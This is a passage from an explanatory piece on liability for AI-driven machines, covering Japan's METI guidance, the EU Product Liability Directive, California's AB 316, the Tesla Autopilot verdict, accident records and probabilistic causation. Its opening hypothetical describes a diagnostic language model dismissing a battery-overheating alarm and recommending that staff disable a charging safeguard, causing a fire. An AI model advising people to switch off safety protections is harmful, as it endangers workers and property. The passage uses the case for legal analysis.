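In the fifth accident, the robot has a language model that diagnoses faults and displays its advice on a touchscreen. The battery overheats, and an alarm indicates that it must not be charged. The language model attributes the alarm to a temporary sensor fault and recommends disabling the safeguard that prevents charging. A worker disables it, and the battery catches fire.

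If the manufacturer meant staff to follow the advice, the language model belongs to the second class, and METI would compare it with an ordinary technician. A technician who saw a temperature alarm would be unlikely to recommend disabling the safeguard, so a court would probably find a design defect. If the manufacturer offered the advice only as an aid, wrong advice alone would not be a defect, provided the manufacturer had explained how to use the advice and that it could be wrong. The deployer would then be expected to check the advice.

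Under either class, the manufacturer may be liable for letting an ordinary worker disable the safeguard. A password or a technician's key could have prevented the fire despite the wrong diagnosis. A court may also reduce the deployer's compensation under either class if the deployer had not trained its staff to question dangerous advice, or if the worker was careless.

METI's distinction depends on whether the person is supposed to check the AI's judgement, so decision support can fall into the second class if users are meant to follow it. Whether a person or a machine carries out the action does not affect the classification, since the worker disables the safeguard by hand in both versions.

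This gives manufacturers a reason to call every output "assistive" in the manual, because that lowers the standard their AI has to meet. METI wants the manual to state the class clearly, and warns that deployers without maintenance expertise may rely too much on the advice. A court should probably also consider what the touchscreen displays and whether anyone on the night shift could have checked the diagnosis. If nobody could, the deployer was relying on the AI, even if the manual called it assistive.

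### How safe a robot has to be

Deciding whether a robot's design is defective requires a standard for how safe it should have been. METI discusses two approaches that legal scholars developed for self-driving cars. One is to compare accident rates, so the maker of a robot that injures fewer people per hour than forklifts do has a strong defence. The other is to consider what should have happened in the particular accident, for example whether a competent forklift driver would have stopped.

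The two approaches can conflict. A fleet with the braking bug might injure fewer people than forklifts did, yet still hit a worker whom any driver would have seen. METI would consider both, along with traditional factors such as the instructions, the robot's usefulness and the cost of a safer design. That leaves courts a lot of discretion. But a low accident rate alone would be a poor defence against the injured worker's claim, since the manufacturer could have fixed the bug without losing any of the robot's advantages.

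Reliable accident rates are also hard to obtain. Suppose forklifts injure someone once every 50,000 hours on average, and a warehouse runs 20 robots for 6,000 hours each in their first year. If the robots were as dangerous as forklifts, they would be expected to cause 120,000 / 50,000 = 2.4 injuries that year, and the probability of no injuries would be e^(−2.4), or about 9 per cent. A first year without injuries would therefore be only moderate evidence that the robots are safer than forklifts.

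### Software and updates under the EU's new rules

EU legislators have settled the question about updates that divided METI's study group. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, a manufacturer cannot escape liability by showing that a defect arose after the sale if the defect came from software or an update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Courts judging whether a product is defective must also consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale, which would matter for a controller that its supplier retrains every day.

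The directive treats software as a product in its own right. In Japan, product liability covers only physical goods and the software that forms part of them. If the utility bought the pump model as separate software, a Japanese householder would probably have to prove that the model's developer was negligent, whereas an EU householder could claim that it was defective.

A deployer can also become a manufacturer under the directive if it develops a product for its own use, so a utility that built its own pump model could be liable for defects in it. The same applies if a company substantially modifies someone else's product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it into service. For example, a warehouse that replaced a robot's navigation software to make it faster might take on the manufacturer's liability.

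Only natural persons can claim compensation under the directive, and they cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes. A worker injured by a robot could claim, but the warehouse company could not claim for its burnt cargo and would have to rely on its contract with the manufacturer or on other national law.

Manufacturers can still avoid liability by proving that, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, nobody could have discovered the defect while the product was in their control. Proving that they themselves did not know about it is not enough. If a learning system fails in a way that no known test could have revealed, the injured person may have nobody to claim compensation from, which would be a financial version of the responsibility gap. Countries may differ on whether to allow this defence. *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability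 Rules* (Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues, 2025) reports that Finland's draft law does not allow it, while Germany, the Netherlands and several others keep it.

The directive does not cover a deployer who carelessly used a product that was not defective. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to address gaps in ordinary liability law, but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). Negligence claims against deployers therefore still depend on each country's law.

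Member states must write the Product Liability Directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and at least four of the 27 have done so. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) lists Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania, and A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) reports that Germany published its law on 27 October. But Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026), from early November, lists only Hungary and Croatia as finished. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland had not published a draft by 4 December, although its government said it would meet the deadline.

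The delay matters because the directive does not apply directly. Until a country passes its own law, an injured person there may have to claim against a manufacturer under the old rules. The old rules will also still apply to products placed on the market or put into service before 9 December 2026. Two identical robots sold a week apart could therefore work side by side for years under different liability rules.

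### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has barred one defence in lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI. A defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor signed the law, AB 316, in October 2025, and it has applied since 1 January 2026.

Under the law, the plaintiff must still prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for her claim. The defendant may still argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. If the pumping station were in California, the utility could argue that it had tested the model thoroughly and that the technician's employer was to blame for the loose sensor, but it could not argue as a defense that the model had decided to stop the pump.

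AB 316 stops companies from using the responsibility gap as a legal excuse, but leaves open the question about foresight on which Matthias's argument depends. A defendant can no longer argue that the machine's autonomy alone excuses it, but can still argue that the particular harm was unforeseeable. For a system that learns, these arguments may be very similar, and courts will have to distinguish them.

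### How a Miami jury divided the fault

Most defendants will blame a person before they blame the machine, as Tesla did in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, drove through a T-junction and hit a parked car, killing a 22-year-old woman standing beside it and seriously injuring her boyfriend. The driver had switched on Autopilot, which steers and controls the speed but requires the driver to watch the road. He was looking for his dropped phone, and his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

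On 1 August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the driver 67 per cent at fault and Tesla 33 per cent. The plaintiffs had argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and gave them too much confidence in it. The jury set compensation at $129 million and added $200 million in *punitive damages*, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others.

| | Compensation | Punitive damages | Total |
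|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's share | $86.4 million | None | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share | $42.6 million | $200 million | $242.6 million |
| Whole award | $129 million | $200 million | $329 million |

Tesla was therefore found a third at fault but ordered to pay almost three quarters of the total award. The driver had settled with the plaintiffs before the trial and was not a defendant, so he was not ordered to pay his share under the verdict. Tesla said it would appeal. It first asked the trial judge to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. She refused in February 2026, leaving the federal appeals court as Tesla's next step.

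Florida law generally makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault. Under the EU directive, by contrast, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage. A manufacturer found liable under that rule for the same crash would owe the victims the whole $129 million in compensation, and could then try to recover part of it from the driver. This protects victims when the driver has no money, but it can make a manufacturer pay for a crash that was mostly someone else's fault.

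The verdict also shows the limits of telling people to supervise. Under METI's classification, Autopilot would probably be assistive, because the driver had to watch the road and make the final judgement. METI accepts that the manufacturer of an assistive system can still be liable if poor explanations lead users to trust it too much. It also cites a legal scholar's view that the safety we expect of a car should account for drivers paying less attention when they rely on features such as automatic braking. METI gives this argument less weight in warehouses, where the user is a business with a duty to plan for safety. It is much stronger for an ordinary motorist, who has no safety department and may have based her idea of the system on advertising.

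### The records that show who was in control

The jury could divide the fault only because it had evidence of what the car and the driver were each doing. Establishing this after an accident requires several kinds of records.

| Record | What it can establish | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | What the system could have detected, and when | Manufacturer or deployer |
| Model version and settings | Which software, limits and thresholds were in use, and who last changed them | Developer for the software, deployer for its own settings |
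| Commands | Whether the AI, a person or a safety function moved the machine | Deployer, or a supplier that runs the AI on its servers |
| Warnings | When the system alerted someone, and how much time was left | Same as for commands |
| Approvals and overrides | Whether a person accepted, changed or stopped the action | Deployer or supplier |
| Cleaning, repair and training records | Whether the deployer followed the instructions | Deployer |

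Each record can change the outcome. At the pumping station, the command log would show that the model stopped pump 3, but only the vibration readings could show that the sensor was loose. The settings would show whether the threshold was still the 60 per cent the manager approved. If someone had lowered it to 40 per cent the week before, investigators would examine that person's role.

The clocks behind separate logs also have to agree. In the Uber crash in Arizona, the safety driver took the wheel less than a fifth of a second after the car's warning. If those events had been in separate logs whose clocks differed by half a second, she could have appeared to take the wheel before the warning.

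The injured person usually holds none of these records. In the Miami case, the car sent data about the crash to Tesla's servers shortly afterwards, but the plaintiffs could not get it from Tesla for years. An expert they hired eventually recovered the data from the car's computer, and Tesla then found its copy. Tesla denied hiding the data on purpose. Plaintiffs with less money or a more badly damaged car might never have obtained the data.

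### When the records are withheld or missing

Under the EU directive, a person who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose what it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the defendant does not disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective. The European Parliament and Council provide for the same presumption in two other situations:

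- The product broke mandatory safety rules that were meant to prevent that kind of damage.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction during foreseeable use.

If the technology is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove her case, she only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is likely to have caused the damage. The defendant can try to disprove all of these presumptions.

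National law will also affect what claimants can prove. Germany's new law lets courts order third parties, including software suppliers and safety authorities, to disclose evidence, according to A&O Shearman. That could help a householder who sues a model's developer when the utility holds the logs. If a third party refuses, the court may be able to penalise it, but the refusal does not create a presumption that the product was defective. Germany also provides for an independent expert to assess whether material such as source code and training data needs to stay secret. Freeman and colleagues note that Denmark's draft would let courts order defendants to compile new documents from existing information, while Finland's would not let courts enforce disclosure with fines. Reed Smith says Finland and Sweden plan to use wording that may make it easier for claimants to benefit from the rule on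 complex technology.

The presumption that applies when a defendant withholds evidence covers only evidence the defendant has. If a manufacturer never recorded which version of a model was running, it has no such record to withhold. This could reward companies for keeping poor records. If the law required the machine to keep a log, the claimant might argue that the lack of one was a breach of a safety rule. Otherwise she would have to rely on an obvious malfunction or on the difficulty of proving her case.

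Records can also be deleted before anyone asks for them. Claimants under the directive have three years from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who could be liable. The minimum storage periods are much shorter, at six months under the AI Act and one year under the Machinery Regulation. A worker injured in January 2028 could sue in December 2030, long after his employer was free to delete the log. A deployer should therefore save all the records as soon as an accident happens. This also protects the deployer, since the log may be its only proof that the robot's software was at fault.

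In Japan, courts can order a party to produce documents. If the party refuses or destroys them, the court may accept the other side's account of what they contained. METI expects companies to object that the documents contain trade secrets. The court must then weigh the harm of disclosure against the need for the evidence. METI's study group also worried that companies would rather pay a settlement than disclose their records. A settlement might satisfy the injured worker, but the operators of other warehouses would learn nothing about the fault.

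Japanese courts have also presumed a defect when someone used a product in the ordinary way and an abnormal event caused harm. The presumption works well for a television that catches fire but less well for a robot, whose behaviour is supposed to vary. If a robot swerves and hits a shelf, it may have malfunctioned or been avoiding a person, and only its sensor data can show which.

Courts have also occasionally presumed negligence. In 1996, Japan's Supreme Court held that a doctor who ignores the precautions on a drug's package insert is presumed negligent if an accident results, unless the doctor had a good reason. A court might reason similarly about a deployer that ignored a robot's cleaning instructions, but METI stresses that such presumptions are exceptions and depend on the case.

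### When only the error rate is known

Even complete records may not show that carelessness caused a particular injury. METI gives the example of a company that inspects products for foreign objects with an AI that detects 70 per cent of them, when it should have used one that detects 90 per cent. If the AI misses an object and somebody gets hurt, the better AI might have missed that object too.

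Out of 1,000 foreign objects, the AI in use misses 300 and the better one would miss 100. Even if its 100 misses were all among those 300, the better AI would have caught the other 200. So, as a rough estimate, the probability that it would have prevented this injury is at least two thirds, if nothing else is known about the object.

In many US courts, a plaintiff in a civil case generally has to show only that her account is more likely than not, so a two-thirds probability could be enough. Japanese courts require "a high degree of probability", and two thirds may fall short without other supporting evidence. A photograph of the object could provide that evidence, because an expert could run it through the better AI to see whether the AI detects the object. If the company kept no images, the claimant has only the statistics.

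Some Japanese courts have dealt with a similar problem by awarding compensation in proportion to the probability of causation. In 1994, a court in Osaka did this for people who might have had Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning caused by industrial pollution. It estimated each person's probability of having the disease at between 15 and 40 per cent, depending on their symptoms, and multiplied a base amount by that figure. In the inspection case, this method would give a person with losses of ¥9 million at least ¥6 million. METI thinks courts should use it only rarely, partly because it is hard to estimate the probability that an AI's output caused the harm.
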